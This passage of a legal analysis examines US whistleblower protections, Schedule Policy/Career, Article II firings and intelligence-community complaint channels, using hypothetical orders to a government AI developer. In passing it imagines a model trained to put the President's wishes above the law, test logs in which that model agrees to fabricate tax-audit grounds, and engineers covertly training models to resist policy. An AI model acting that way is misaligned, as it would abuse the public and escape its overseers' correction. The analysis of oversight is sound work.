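If an employee reports an unlawful presidential order to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and OSC refers her disclosure, the head of her agency investigates, and he may be the person who passed the order down. His report then goes to the President, who gave the order, and to Congress. The procedure is worth using because Congress receives the report, although a committee controlled by the President's party may not do much with it. Also sending the disclosure to an inspector general and to members of Congress from both parties would make it harder for one official to suppress.

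### Reporting Order B

Reporting Order B, the instruction to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law, is much riskier because the agency will call the order a lawful policy choice. If the engineer calls the model a danger to the public, the agency will say the harm is too speculative because it depends on what some future user asks for.

An employee's best evidence would be the developer's own tests. A log in which the model agrees to fabricate grounds for a tax audit is evidence of a more specific harm than a general warning about loyalty, especially if the agency has already set a deployment date. If her managers tell her to leave that log out of a report, she can also invoke the protection against censorship. She has a better case if she reports these facts than if she argues that the project is wrong.

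Congress could forbid Order B, but only if it knows about the training. A separate, older statute, 5 U.S.C. 7211, bars interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress. It seems to cover a plain description of the training, because the information doesn't have to concern illegality or danger. But the statute provides no remedy for an employee whose agency punishes her for giving Congress information. To get her job back, she would still have to persuade the MSPB that what she told Congress was a protected disclosure.

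## Schedule Policy/Career and the loss of outside enforcement

The rights to refuse unlawful orders and to report misuse protect only employees in covered positions, and the President can remove a position from coverage by signing an order. In June 2026 President Trump did this to the jobs of about 8,000 career employees by placing them in Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies must still forbid retaliation against these employees, but they enforce the ban themselves.

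### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Trump created the category, then called Schedule F, in October 2020 with Executive Order 13957, for career staff whose jobs influence policy and who normally stay on when a new president arrives. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before any agency had moved anyone into it. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued regulations that let employees appeal to the MSPB if their agency reclassified them against their will.

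On the first day of his second term, Trump reinstated the category under its present name in Executive Order 14171. OPM estimated that it would cover about 50,000 jobs. The agency received more than 40,500 comments on its proposed rule, and in February 2026 it published a final rule that repealed the 2024 regulations. The final rule did not move anyone into the category either, because OPM left the choice of jobs to the President.

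Trump made that choice on 3 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14410, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026). Its appendix lists the affected jobs by agency, title and position number. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, put the total at about 8,000. About 97% were at grade GS-15, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, or above. According to OPM's director, Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the employees changed status on the day Trump signed, and agencies had seven days to tell them.

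The list is much shorter than OPM's estimate, but it can grow. Trump's order directs agency heads to propose any other jobs they think fit the description, and the administration extended the category at the State Department in August.

### How an employee loses her protection

Section 2302 doesn't cover jobs of a policy-making character, and chapter 75 of Title 5 uses nearly the same phrase to deny their holders notice before a firing and the right to appeal it. Employees therefore lose both kinds of protection when the President decides that their jobs fit the phrase and moves them into the new schedule. The Congressional Research Service explains that OPM also removed, by regulation, the chapter 43 procedures for demoting or firing poor performers for these employees.

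An employee in Schedule Policy/Career can't take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) or appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Long service doesn't help, because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), in answers to agencies' questions, said that employees in the schedule are at-will "at all times". If the agency cites misconduct or poor performance as the reason for firing her, she also loses her severance pay.

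A second exclusion in Section 2302, which does not mention policy, lets the President exclude any position from the section if he determines that this is "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration". Trump used the same words in the June order, but to justify taking the listed jobs out of the competitive service. It is unclear whether he also meant to use the second exclusion, although OPM cites both exclusions in its guidance.

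A president could use the second exclusion against ordinary engineers, such as those who maintain a computing cluster, without claiming that they make policy. The engineers could still appeal a firing if they had served long enough, but section 2302 would no longer cover them.

Either exclusion has to come before the personnel action, but the text doesn't require it to come before the employee's report. A president who learned that an engineer had gone to Congress could exclude her job and then let the agency fire her. She could argue that the exclusion was itself retaliation, but it isn't obvious which body would hear the argument.

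### Enforcement by the agency's own lawyers

Trump's orders require each agency to adopt rules against the same practices that section 2302(b) prohibits. OPM's *Policy Template* gives agencies a model to adapt. The list of forbidden practices in the February 2026 version, which OPM revised in June, closely follows the statute. It includes retaliation for whistleblowing and for refusing an unlawful order, and it keeps the disinterested-observer test for reports.

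The procedure is very different from the one for covered positions. Suppose that the head of testing at a government AI developer loses her job after she tells an inspector general about a falsified safety report. Under the template:

1. She has 15 business days to complain to the agency's Office of General Counsel. (OSC can take up events from the previous three years.)
2. The General Counsel decides whether and how to investigate, and chooses an "unbiased agency official" from the same office to rule on the complaint.
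3. She receives a written decision within 60 days of complaining. The official can order corrective action, but the template does not specify whether that includes her job or her lost pay.
4. The decision becomes final 15 days later. Before then the General Counsel or the agency head can reopen it on their own initiative. She has no right to ask anyone else to review it.

An employee might get her job back much faster through her agency's general counsel than through the MSPB. A conscientious general counsel could correct a middle manager's petty retaliation within two months, and most retaliation is probably of that kind.

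The procedure is much less likely to work when the order came from the top. The general counsel of a large department is normally a political appointee, whom the President can fire. His office may have advised that the order was lawful. Executive Order 14215 would also bind him to any opinion the President or the Attorney General gives on the question.

The template also leaves out some of the rules that help a whistleblower at the MSPB. It doesn't require the agency to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and it provides no way to suspend the firing during the investigation. Agencies may write their own procedures, so some could add these safeguards and others could offer less protection than the template.

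### Other places to complain

An employee in the schedule can also file an ordinary grievance, but OPM's *Template Policy on Administrative Grievances under Schedule Policy/Career* rules out review by an arbitrator, a court or any other third party. Employees who were in a union's bargaining unit before the change remain in it for now, and some may be able to take a firing to an arbitrator under an existing union contract. But agencies must ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which oversees federal unions, to decide whether jobs that make or determine policy belong in a bargaining unit. A newly founded AI developer would have no such contract.

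Employees may be able to turn to the courts. In 1957 the Supreme Court overturned the firing of the diplomat John Service because the State Department had not followed its own regulations, even though the Secretary of State had absolute discretion to dismiss him. An engineer's manager could argue that her agency likewise has to follow its anti-retaliation policy. However, Trump's June order disclaims any intention to create rights enforceable against the government. In 1988 the Court also held that some employees who had no appeal under the civil service law could not sue instead. Congress later gave many of them an appeal but kept the exclusion for policy jobs.

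She could still bring a claim under the Constitution. The First Amendment protects much of what public employees say as citizens on matters of public concern, but since 2006 it has not protected what they say as part of their official duties. An engineer's memo to her boss about a dangerous test result would usually count as part of those duties and so would not be protected.

An employee in the schedule can still give evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress, and OSC can still refer a disclosure to the head of her agency. But if the agency then fires her for reporting, OSC cannot help her. Career employees who move to a job outside the schedule can regain their civil service protections, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

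### Whether an AI engineer would be in the schedule

Few engineers would be in Schedule Policy/Career today. The order lists the Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, along with the commission's chief information officer and chief information security officer. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, it includes a director of technology and many export policy analysts. The only entries for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests AI models for the government, are for policy advisers, not researchers.

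Some entries are harder to connect with policy, including a property management officer and a supervisory nutritionist at the Agriculture Department and an operations research analyst at the Forest Service. Their duties may justify the label, but readers can't tell because the order gives only titles and numbers.

OPM's guidance would allow a much longer list. It counts "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" draft regulations and other non-public policy proposals as a sign that a job influences policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the final rule does not define the statutory phrase any further. Someone who writes the document setting out how a government model should behave would easily meet the guidance's description. An engineer who reads the logs of a model that officials use to draft regulations might also meet it, even if she only fixes bugs.

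A shared position description could also bring engineers into Schedule Policy/Career. OPM moves only jobs that match the title, office and position description number in the President's order, but agencies often hire many people under one description. If the President listed the number for "AI research scientist", everyone hired under it could change status together. OPM says agencies should give a different description to staff whose duties are not substantially the same as those of the policy job, which leaves each agency to decide which of its scientists influence policy. To reverse a listing, the agency has to petition OPM, which then makes a recommendation to the President.

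Many AI specialists are unlikely to be moved into Schedule Policy/Career for now. OPM told agencies not to use the schedule for staff hired under an agency's own statutory authority until it issues further guidance (Kupor, 2026, *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*). The Pentagon's "highly qualified experts" probably fall into that group. So would the staff of a new developer if Congress gave it its own hiring system, but they would then depend on whatever protections Congress wrote into it.

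### The lab's managers and its engineers

The director of a government AI developer, its heads of safety and security, and whoever decides how the model should behave would be obvious candidates for the schedule, because they all make or advise on policy in the ordinary sense. They would usually be the first to receive a bad order and would know the most about its purpose.

Suppose the White House sends the lab's director Order A, which tells her to search government records for the President's opponents. She must refuse because obeying would be a crime, but she could be fired the same day. OPM tells agencies to consult it first and to give notice except in cases of serious misconduct, but an agency could call the refusal misconduct. Her successor can then split up the work and ask one engineer to link two databases. That engineer may still hold a covered position, but she doesn't have enough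 information to know that she should use its protections.

An engineer also needs a manager who will testify that her work was good and an agency lawyer who will confirm that the order looked illegal. Both would have to be willing to contradict the White House, and both may be at-will employees. The administration has also moved the MSPB's attorney-advisers, who draft its decisions, into Schedule Policy/Career, according to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth 2026).

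Order B, the instruction to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law, puts engineers at more risk of reclassification. The agency would probably defend the order by arguing that a model's priorities are a policy decision. That argument also supports the claim that engineers who train those priorities into the model are making policy, which would justify moving them into Schedule Policy/Career. It would be harder to make that claim about an engineer who only connects databases.

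### The case for the schedule

The administration again argues mainly from accountability, saying that an elected president needs to be able to remove officials who won't do their jobs. Trump wrote in the June order that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could do so for seriously poor performance. OPM's (2026) summary of the final rule also mentions employees who obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

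Kupor points out that Congress exempted policy jobs from the removal procedures, and he denies that the schedule brings back patronage. Agencies must hire on merit, and Trump's order forbids them to demand a pledge of personal or political loyalty. Employees must carry out the administration's policies as well as they can, "consistent with their constitutional oath". Because agencies must ban retaliation for refusing an unlawful order, the administration can argue that it asks employees to obey only lawful ones.

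The argument for quick removal has some force at an AI developer. An engineer who disliked a lawful policy could quietly train a model to resist it, and the public would have no way to notice this or vote her out. A manager who suspected this might struggle to prove it to a judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), so the power to remove her quickly would be useful.

### The case against it

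Shaub (2025), a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy wrote to OPM that the proposal would "politicize the civil service" and override 142 years of legislation, starting with the Pendleton Act of 1883. The act began to replace the spoils system, under which presidents gave government jobs to their supporters.

Critics also dispute which jobs Congress exempted. The 2024 regulations limited the statutory exemption to political appointees, who expect to leave with the president who appointed them. Schedule Policy/Career applies it to career employees, who are supposed to stay when the president changes. The Congressional Research Service finds that the current reading is broader than that of past administrations. But the statute does not use the term "political appointee", and it leaves the decision about each job to the President.

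The ban on loyalty tests is hard to rely on when nobody outside the agency can examine why it fired someone. A manager who wanted to fire an engineer for disloyalty could cite performance, and the agency's own lawyers would judge whether that was true. The ban would still deter a manager who had put the real reason in an email.

The accountability argument supports making it easier to fire poor performers, but it gives much less support to taking retaliation cases away from the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). A president can remove an official who ignores his lawful instructions even if an outside body checks that the agency isn't punishing her for reporting a crime. Employees lose both their protection against firing and OSC's review of retaliation because Congress used one phrase for two purposes, and Congress could separate them again. At an AI developer, it is hard to see what staff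 have done to a model, which is also a reason to protect the few people who can.

### The lawsuits against the schedule

The National Treasury Employees Union sued over Schedule F within days of its creation in 2020 and dropped the case after Biden revoked the order. The union sued again on the day Trump reinstated the schedule. A federal court in Washington put that case on hold while OPM wrote its rule. In March 2026, the court allowed the union to file a new complaint within 14 days of any order that moved jobs into the schedule. Trump signed such an order in June. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports environmental whistleblowers, brought a separate case in Maryland with several unions. Neither court appears to have decided yet whether the schedule is lawful.

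One argument rests on *NTEU v. Horner*, a 1988 decision in a case also brought by the Treasury union. The appeals court in Washington held that OPM could take jobs out of the competitive service only when "necessary" for "conditions of good administration", and that OPM had not justified doing so. The June order repeats those words as a finding. Agencies had to explain each proposal to OPM, but the order gives only general reasons for all 8,000 jobs.

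The administration replies that the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions, does not apply to the President because he, unlike OPM, is not an agency. This may be one reason the final rule left the selection of jobs to him. Opponents can instead argue that he exceeded the power Congress gave him, though courts are usually reluctant to second-guess a president on that ground.

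An employee fired after reclassification could make a third argument, that civil service law gave her a legitimate expectation of keeping her job and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take that away without due process. The Congressional Research Service thinks this claim becomes weaker if the schedule survives. An engineer would probably have a better case than a chief information officer, since it is much harder to argue that an engineer's job was ever about policy.

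### Firings under Article II

The administration also fires career staff without using the schedule. It claims that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, lets him or his appointees dismiss them regardless of civil service law. The Justice Department has fired hundreds of employees on this basis, including immigration judges and people who had worked on investigations of Trump, according to Government Executive (2026).

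One of them was Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years and the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director. On 16 July 2025 she received an email dismissing her "[p]ursuant to Article II". CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that the department gave no reason and later admitted it had rated her work "outstanding" every year from 2019 to 2024.

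The Justice Department tried to have Comey's lawsuit thrown out, arguing that she should have gone to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) refused in April, because the department had relied only on the Constitution when it fired her, and the MSPB handles dismissals under the civil service law. She won on 26 October, when Furman (2026) held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the Attorney General may remove prosecutors only for the reasons and by the procedures in the civil service law. He rejected the claim that Article II overrides that law, because he thought the claim contradicted "nearly two centuries" of Supreme Court precedent.

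Furman ordered the government to reinstate Comey retroactively, with back pay up to 20 December 2025, because he inferred that she had taken another job by then. He did not decide whether the Justice Department had fired her for political reasons, and the department plans to appeal, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*.

Mary Comans won a similar ruling earlier in 2026. She was the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, supervising about 450 people, until the administration fired her in February 2025. Judge Michael Nachmanoff relied on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 case about a naval cadet engineer, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of "inferior officers". Inferior officers exercise significant legal authority under a more senior officer's supervision. Nachmanoff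 found that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of a commission, had not overturned *Perkins*.

Other employees can cite these rulings. Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for people the administration has fired, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that the rulings matter to everyone who received a similar letter. But trial judges' decisions don't bind other courts, and the MSPB has taken the opposite view. On 20 March it upheld the firing of two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, accepting that the Attorney General can dismiss inferior officers without restriction. The full Federal Circuit agreed in June to hear their appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). Its decision will carry more weight than either trial judge's because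 the Federal Circuit reviews most MSPB decisions.

Most engineers at a government AI developer would not be officers, so they would keep their statutory rights even under the MSPB's view. Officer status depends on legal authority rather than seniority. Nachmanoff doubted that Comans was an officer despite her staff of 450. Baker and her co-authors think she probably was, because the agency's regulations let her approve certain disaster costs.

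The distinction would matter to an AI developer's head of safety. If a regulation gave her the power to block the release of a dangerous model, a court would be more likely to treat her as an officer. If the Supreme Court then adopted the administration's theory, the President could fire her for using that power, despite any protection Congress had given her.

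## Reporting from inside the intelligence agencies

An engineer who left a civilian AI developer to do the same work inside the National Security Agency (NSA) would lose most of the rights described so far. Section 2302 of Title 5 wouldn't cover her, so she would have no statutory right to refuse an unlawful order and couldn't take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). She could still report misuse of the model to Congress, but if the facts were classified she would have to go through an inspector general and, usually, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies for the President. Other statutes forbid her agency from punishing her for reporting, but only the executive branch enforces them.

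### Which agencies the exclusion covers

Section 2302 names seven agencies that it doesn't cover: the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI. (The FBI has its own whistleblower statute, and since 2022 its staff have been able to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.)

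The intelligence community has 18 members, more than section 2302 names. The section doesn't name the intelligence offices in the Energy, State and Treasury departments, so civilian staff there keep the ordinary whistleblower protections unless a president takes them away. A developer in the Energy Department's intelligence office could start with those protections, while one at the NSA would start without them.

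### Whether the President could designate an AI developer

The President can also exclude agencies or units whose "principal function" is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, though a developer that served the whole government probably couldn't be excluded on this ground. If a developer's model mainly sorted intercepted messages, staff could still argue that building a tool for intelligence work is not itself intelligence work. The government would probably answer that Congress treats the National Reconnaissance Office as an intelligence agency even though it mainly builds and runs satellites.

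The President could designate only the team that adapts the model for intelligence work, rather than the whole developer, or move the model to the NSA, which needs no designation.

It isn't clear who would stop a president from stretching the definition, since the statute leaves the determination to him. The closest comparison is another part of Title 5, which lets the President end collective bargaining at an agency if a primary function of the agency is intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative or national security work. In March 2025 President Trump applied it to a long list of agencies, including most of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and an appeals court let the order take effect while a union's lawsuit continued. The whistleblower exclusion is narrower, because intelligence has to be the agency's principal function and national security work in general doesn't count. An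 engineer at a general-purpose developer would have a good argument that a designation was unlawful, but she would probably be making it after losing her job.

When the President designates a unit, its employees lose Section 2302 protection only against actions the agency takes afterward. Suppose a manager moves an engineer to a worse job in March, the President designates her unit in April, and the agency fires her in May. Section 2302 still covers the transfer but not the firing. As with reclassified jobs, the designation can come after she makes her report.

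### Urgent concerns and the route to Congress

Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act in 1998 after finding that the lack of a statutory way to report wrongdoing "may have impaired the flow of information" to its intelligence committees, according to DeVine's (2024) Congressional Research Service history, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. The act set out how staff and contractors could report an "urgent concern" but, despite its name, didn't protect anyone from reprisal.

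The current definition, in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, covers three kinds of wrongdoing:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy
- a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, or the wilful withholding of such a fact
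- a reprisal, or the threat of one, for reporting an urgent concern.

A "problem" or "deficiency" can qualify even if nobody has broken a law, but it has to concern an intelligence activity. The exclusion for policy disagreements is stricter than the one in section 2302, which still protects an employee who reasonably believes that a policy shows wrongdoing.

An engineer at the NSA could go to the Defense Department's inspector general or to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who works alongside the director of national intelligence. The President's designated units also have access to an inspector general under a parallel statute, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*. If she chose the inspector general of the intelligence community, the procedure would be:

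1. She reports the concern in writing and confirms that she intends to take it to Congress.
2. Within 14 calendar days of that confirmation, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible, and sends it to the director with his finding.
3. Within 7 calendar days, the director forwards it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or doesn't pass it on accurately, she can contact the committees herself. She must first notify the director through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the director's instructions on security.

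In the best case, the committees receive the complaint 21 days after she confirms her intention. The fourth step has no deadline, so the director can hold up the complaint indefinitely by never sending the security instructions. No court can review what the director or the inspector general does under this procedure.

She can always tell a member of either committee that she has filed a complaint and the date she filed it, as long as she reveals nothing else. A member who knows the date can then ask what has happened to the complaint.

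A closed route makes sense because a report about a model trained on intercepted messages might reveal whose messages the NSA can read, and both committees have staff and rooms cleared for such secrets. DeVine adds that employees who trust the official route are less likely to leak.

This route is weak because it depends on people the complaint may accuse. The director has general supervision of the inspector general and can stop an investigation if he or she judges this necessary to protect "vital national security interests", but the committees must receive the reasons within seven days. The parallel statute requires an agency head with a conflict of interest to pass the complaint to the director of national intelligence, but the statute on the director's own inspector general has no such rule for complaints about the director. Jay Clayton, the current director, also leads the President's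 Super Intelligence Force, so a complaint about a government model could easily concern him.

### Protection from reprisal

President Obama issued the first specific protections in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbade agencies to punish intelligence employees, or take away their clearances, for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels. Congress put most of this into law in 2014. The ban on punishing staff is now section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*.

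Unlike the ordinary whistleblower law, section 3234 protects employees who report mismanagement that isn't "gross". But it protects only lawful disclosures to the employee's supervisors, the head of the agency, the director, an inspector general, or the intelligence committees and their members. An NSA engineer who gives a journalist an unclassified memo has no protection under section 3234, though an employee in a position covered by section 2302 might be protected under that section. Like section 2302, section 3234 excludes policy-making jobs.

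The statute leaves enforcement to the President. Under the directive, an employee who has suffered a reprisal complains within her agency, and its inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy. The agency's head has to consider the recommendation but can reject it. The employee can then ask the inspector general of the intelligence community to convene and chair an external review panel of three members, but he can refuse. If he agrees, the panel has 180 days to complete its review, and the agency's head can reject its recommendation too. Congress wrote the panels into statute in 2022.

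In 2016, an early panel found that the NSA's inspector general had retaliated against a whistleblower, and the agency's director proposed to fire the inspector general. But employees have seldom won. Journalists reported in 2018 that an official review of 190 reprisal claims at six intelligence agencies found that only one had succeeded, after 742 days.

The protection also has a large exception for dismissals under certain national security powers, such as the CIA director's power to remove anyone when he considers it in the interests of the United States. The agency only has to notify the intelligence committees within 30 days, and doesn't have to show that the dismissal was unrelated to the employee's report.

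Section 3234 doesn't mention a right to sue. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* that courts couldn't review whether the CIA director was right to use his dismissal power, but could hear a claim that he had violated the Constitution. An engineer could bring a First Amendment claim, but the amendment doesn't protect what employees say as part of their official duties.

### No protection for refusing

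None of these laws protects an intelligence employee who refuses an unlawful order. Section 2302(b)(9) protects using a grievance procedure, testifying for a colleague, cooperating with an inspector general, and refusing to break the law. When Congress expanded section 3234 in March 2022, it added close equivalents of the first three protections but not the fourth.

An NSA engineer who receives all of Order A, the instruction to search government records for the President's opponents, is therefore in a worse position than a civil servant elsewhere. She has to refuse, because obeying would be a crime, but no statute written for intelligence staff forbids her agency from firing her for refusing.

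She can protect herself a little by telling her supervisor which law the order would break. That is a disclosure to someone in her chain of command, so section 3234 covers it even though it doesn't cover the refusal. If the agency fired her, it would have to maintain that it did so because she refused and not because of what she said. Some military veterans at the Defense Department's intelligence agencies can also appeal a firing to the MSPB and argue that they didn't have to obey the order, but most of their colleagues can't.

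### Security clearances

Security clearances are a gap in the ordinary whistleblower law, and they matter even more in an intelligence agency, because an employee without one usually can't enter the building or open the files.

The 1988 ruling behind that gap, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then fired him because every job at the base was sensitive. The Supreme Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and that an outside board of non-experts shouldn't second-guess it. The MSPB can check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied or revoked it, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether a transfer to a job that didn't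 need one was feasible.

The Court allowed that Congress might provide otherwise. In 2014 Congress did so in part by adding 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), which forbids agencies to use security clearances to retaliate against staff who make protected reports. It applies across the executive branch, so it would also help an engineer at a department outside the intelligence agencies.

She has 90 days to appeal within her agency and, if she loses, 60 more to appeal to the director of national intelligence. If she wins, the agency has to restore her position as nearly as it can, and may have to pay damages of up to $300,000. But the agency can defeat her claim by showing that it would probably have made the same decision anyway, whereas at the MSPB it would need clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard. The official deciding the appeal must also give the "utmost deference" to the agency's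 view of the threat to national security. Courts cannot review the outcome under the statute.

Suspension is an even easier way to retaliate. An employee under investigation can't appeal a suspension of a year or less, and the head of the agency can certify that a longer one is necessary. An agency could suspend an engineer the day she objected to a training run and still be investigating her when the model was in use.

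Before 2025, presidents rarely used security clearances publicly against critics. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them as a group of offences such as politicising or leaking intelligence, but did not publish evidence against each person. The 37 included Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who specialised in AI. According to press reports, the agency's acting director had tried to keep him.

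Courts can sometimes intervene when the government revokes a security clearance. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. In December Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's access while his lawsuit continued, because the government had probably punished him for his legal work without assessing him individually. An engineer could cite that ruling if the White House put her on a list of people whose clearances it was revoking. The ruling would help her much less if her agency opened an ordinary investigation and recorded a plausible security reason.

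### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general. White House officials had told the employee that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, in a phone call, to investigate Joe Biden and his son. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire had until 2 September to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

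Instead, he consulted White House lawyers, who told him that executive privilege covered much of it. He also asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) for an opinion. Its *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that he didn't have to forward the complaint. At the time, an urgent concern had to involve an intelligence activity under the director's authority. OLC took this to mean work done by the intelligence agencies themselves, such as gathering intelligence. The President's call was diplomacy, and the President isn't a member of the intelligence community.

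Atkinson had argued that the director is responsible for protecting elections against foreign interference. OLC replied that, even if so, the President's call did not arise from any intelligence activity. It recommended sending such complaints to the Justice Department, which had already received this one. According to DeVine, the department ended its review that September after concluding that no campaign finance violation had occurred.

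The complaint reached Congress anyway, largely because Atkinson told the committees that it existed, as a separate clause requires when the inspector general and the director can't settle a dispute. In a letter dated 6 September, Atkinson pointed out that earlier directors had passed on even complaints that weren't urgent. Maguire forwarded the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late, after the White House had released its record of the call. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump fired Atkinson that April.

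In 2022, Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what is an urgent concern. It also dropped the requirements that the activity fall under the director's authority and involve classified information. A complaint must still relate to an "intelligence activity", so OLC could repeat much of its argument. Executive Order 14215 requires federal employees to accept the Attorney General's opinions on the law. An inspector general could argue that an executive order can't override the statute's grant of "sole authority". If the inspector general yielded, the employee who complained could not go to court.

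### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The second test came after those reforms, on 21 May 2025, when an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Gabbard herself. It alleged that officials had restricted distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

According to press reports that the Associated Press could not immediately confirm, the restricted report concerned an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

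Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, first decided that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true, but she couldn't tell whether it was credible. The employee chose to go directly to the committees. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation didn't appear credible and that she still couldn't assess the second. Her office closed the complaint that month.

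The employee still had the right to take the complaint to the committees, but needed security instructions from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly. Gabbard approved the complaint's release on 30 January 2026, and leaders of Congress and the intelligence committees began reading it on 2 February, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026). They had to hand it back afterwards. The Wall Street Journal had revealed the complaint's existence on 2 February, more than eight months after the employee filed it.

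*Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Gabbard's office blamed the delay in giving Congress the complaint on a long legal review of its classified details and a government shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said congressional leaders had spent six months negotiating for it.

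*Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress* (Martina, 2026) quotes Gabbard's defence that the 21-day limit applies only if an inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and apparently credible. She also wrote that nobody had told her until 4 December that she needed to issue instructions. Her reading of the deadline is reasonable, because the statute gives an employee whose complaint isn't found credible a different route, but her office controlled that route too. Her lawyers may have received the monthly requests and not passed them on.

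The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief lawmakers himself. Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Bakaj told CNN that he was still waiting for instructions on how to share the complaint with the full committees, and that officials had raised executive privilege.

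After reading the complaint, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, agreed that it wasn't credible, while Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said he still had concerns about its contents and the delay. Gabbard left office in June 2026. No public finding appears to settle the second allegation.

Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025, told Congress that he would probably not have considered the complaint an urgent concern. The Associated Press reported that the complaint would then never have reached lawmakers. DeVine, by contrast, thinks Congress wanted the 1998 Act to let employees report wrongdoing whether or not officials considered it urgent. The 2022 reform stopped OLC from overruling an inspector general like Atkinson, but it also means that an employee has nobody to appeal to if the inspector general decides against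 her.

### Order A as an urgent concern

If the NSA ran the government's model and its staff received Order A, an engineer who had seen the whole order could report a flagrant violation of law in the operation of an intelligence activity, which fits the definition of an urgent concern well. The agency might argue that a search for the President's critics isn't intelligence work, since no law authorises the NSA to do it, but on that reasoning the worst abuses would never count as urgent concerns. Even OLC accepted in its 2019 opinion that the statute covers serious abuses arising within the intelligence community.

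The complaint would be less likely to qualify if the NSA only supplied the model and White House staff ran the search. OLC could then say, as it did about the call to Ukraine, that the misconduct happened outside the intelligence agencies. An engineer's complaint would therefore be stronger if it described what the NSA itself did, such as connecting the databases or giving the staff access.

The inspector general must also report possible crimes to the Attorney General, with a copy to the director. If the Attorney General had approved the search, the report would mainly warn him that somebody had complained. The inspector general would generally keep the engineer's name confidential, but only a few people might have known enough to write the complaint.

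Three weeks is long enough to run the search many times. If the inspector general doubted her account and the director was slow to give her instructions, the list could be months old before a committee read her complaint. Her quickest lawful step would be to tell committee members of both parties, on the day she filed, that a complaint existed.

### Order B as an urgent concern

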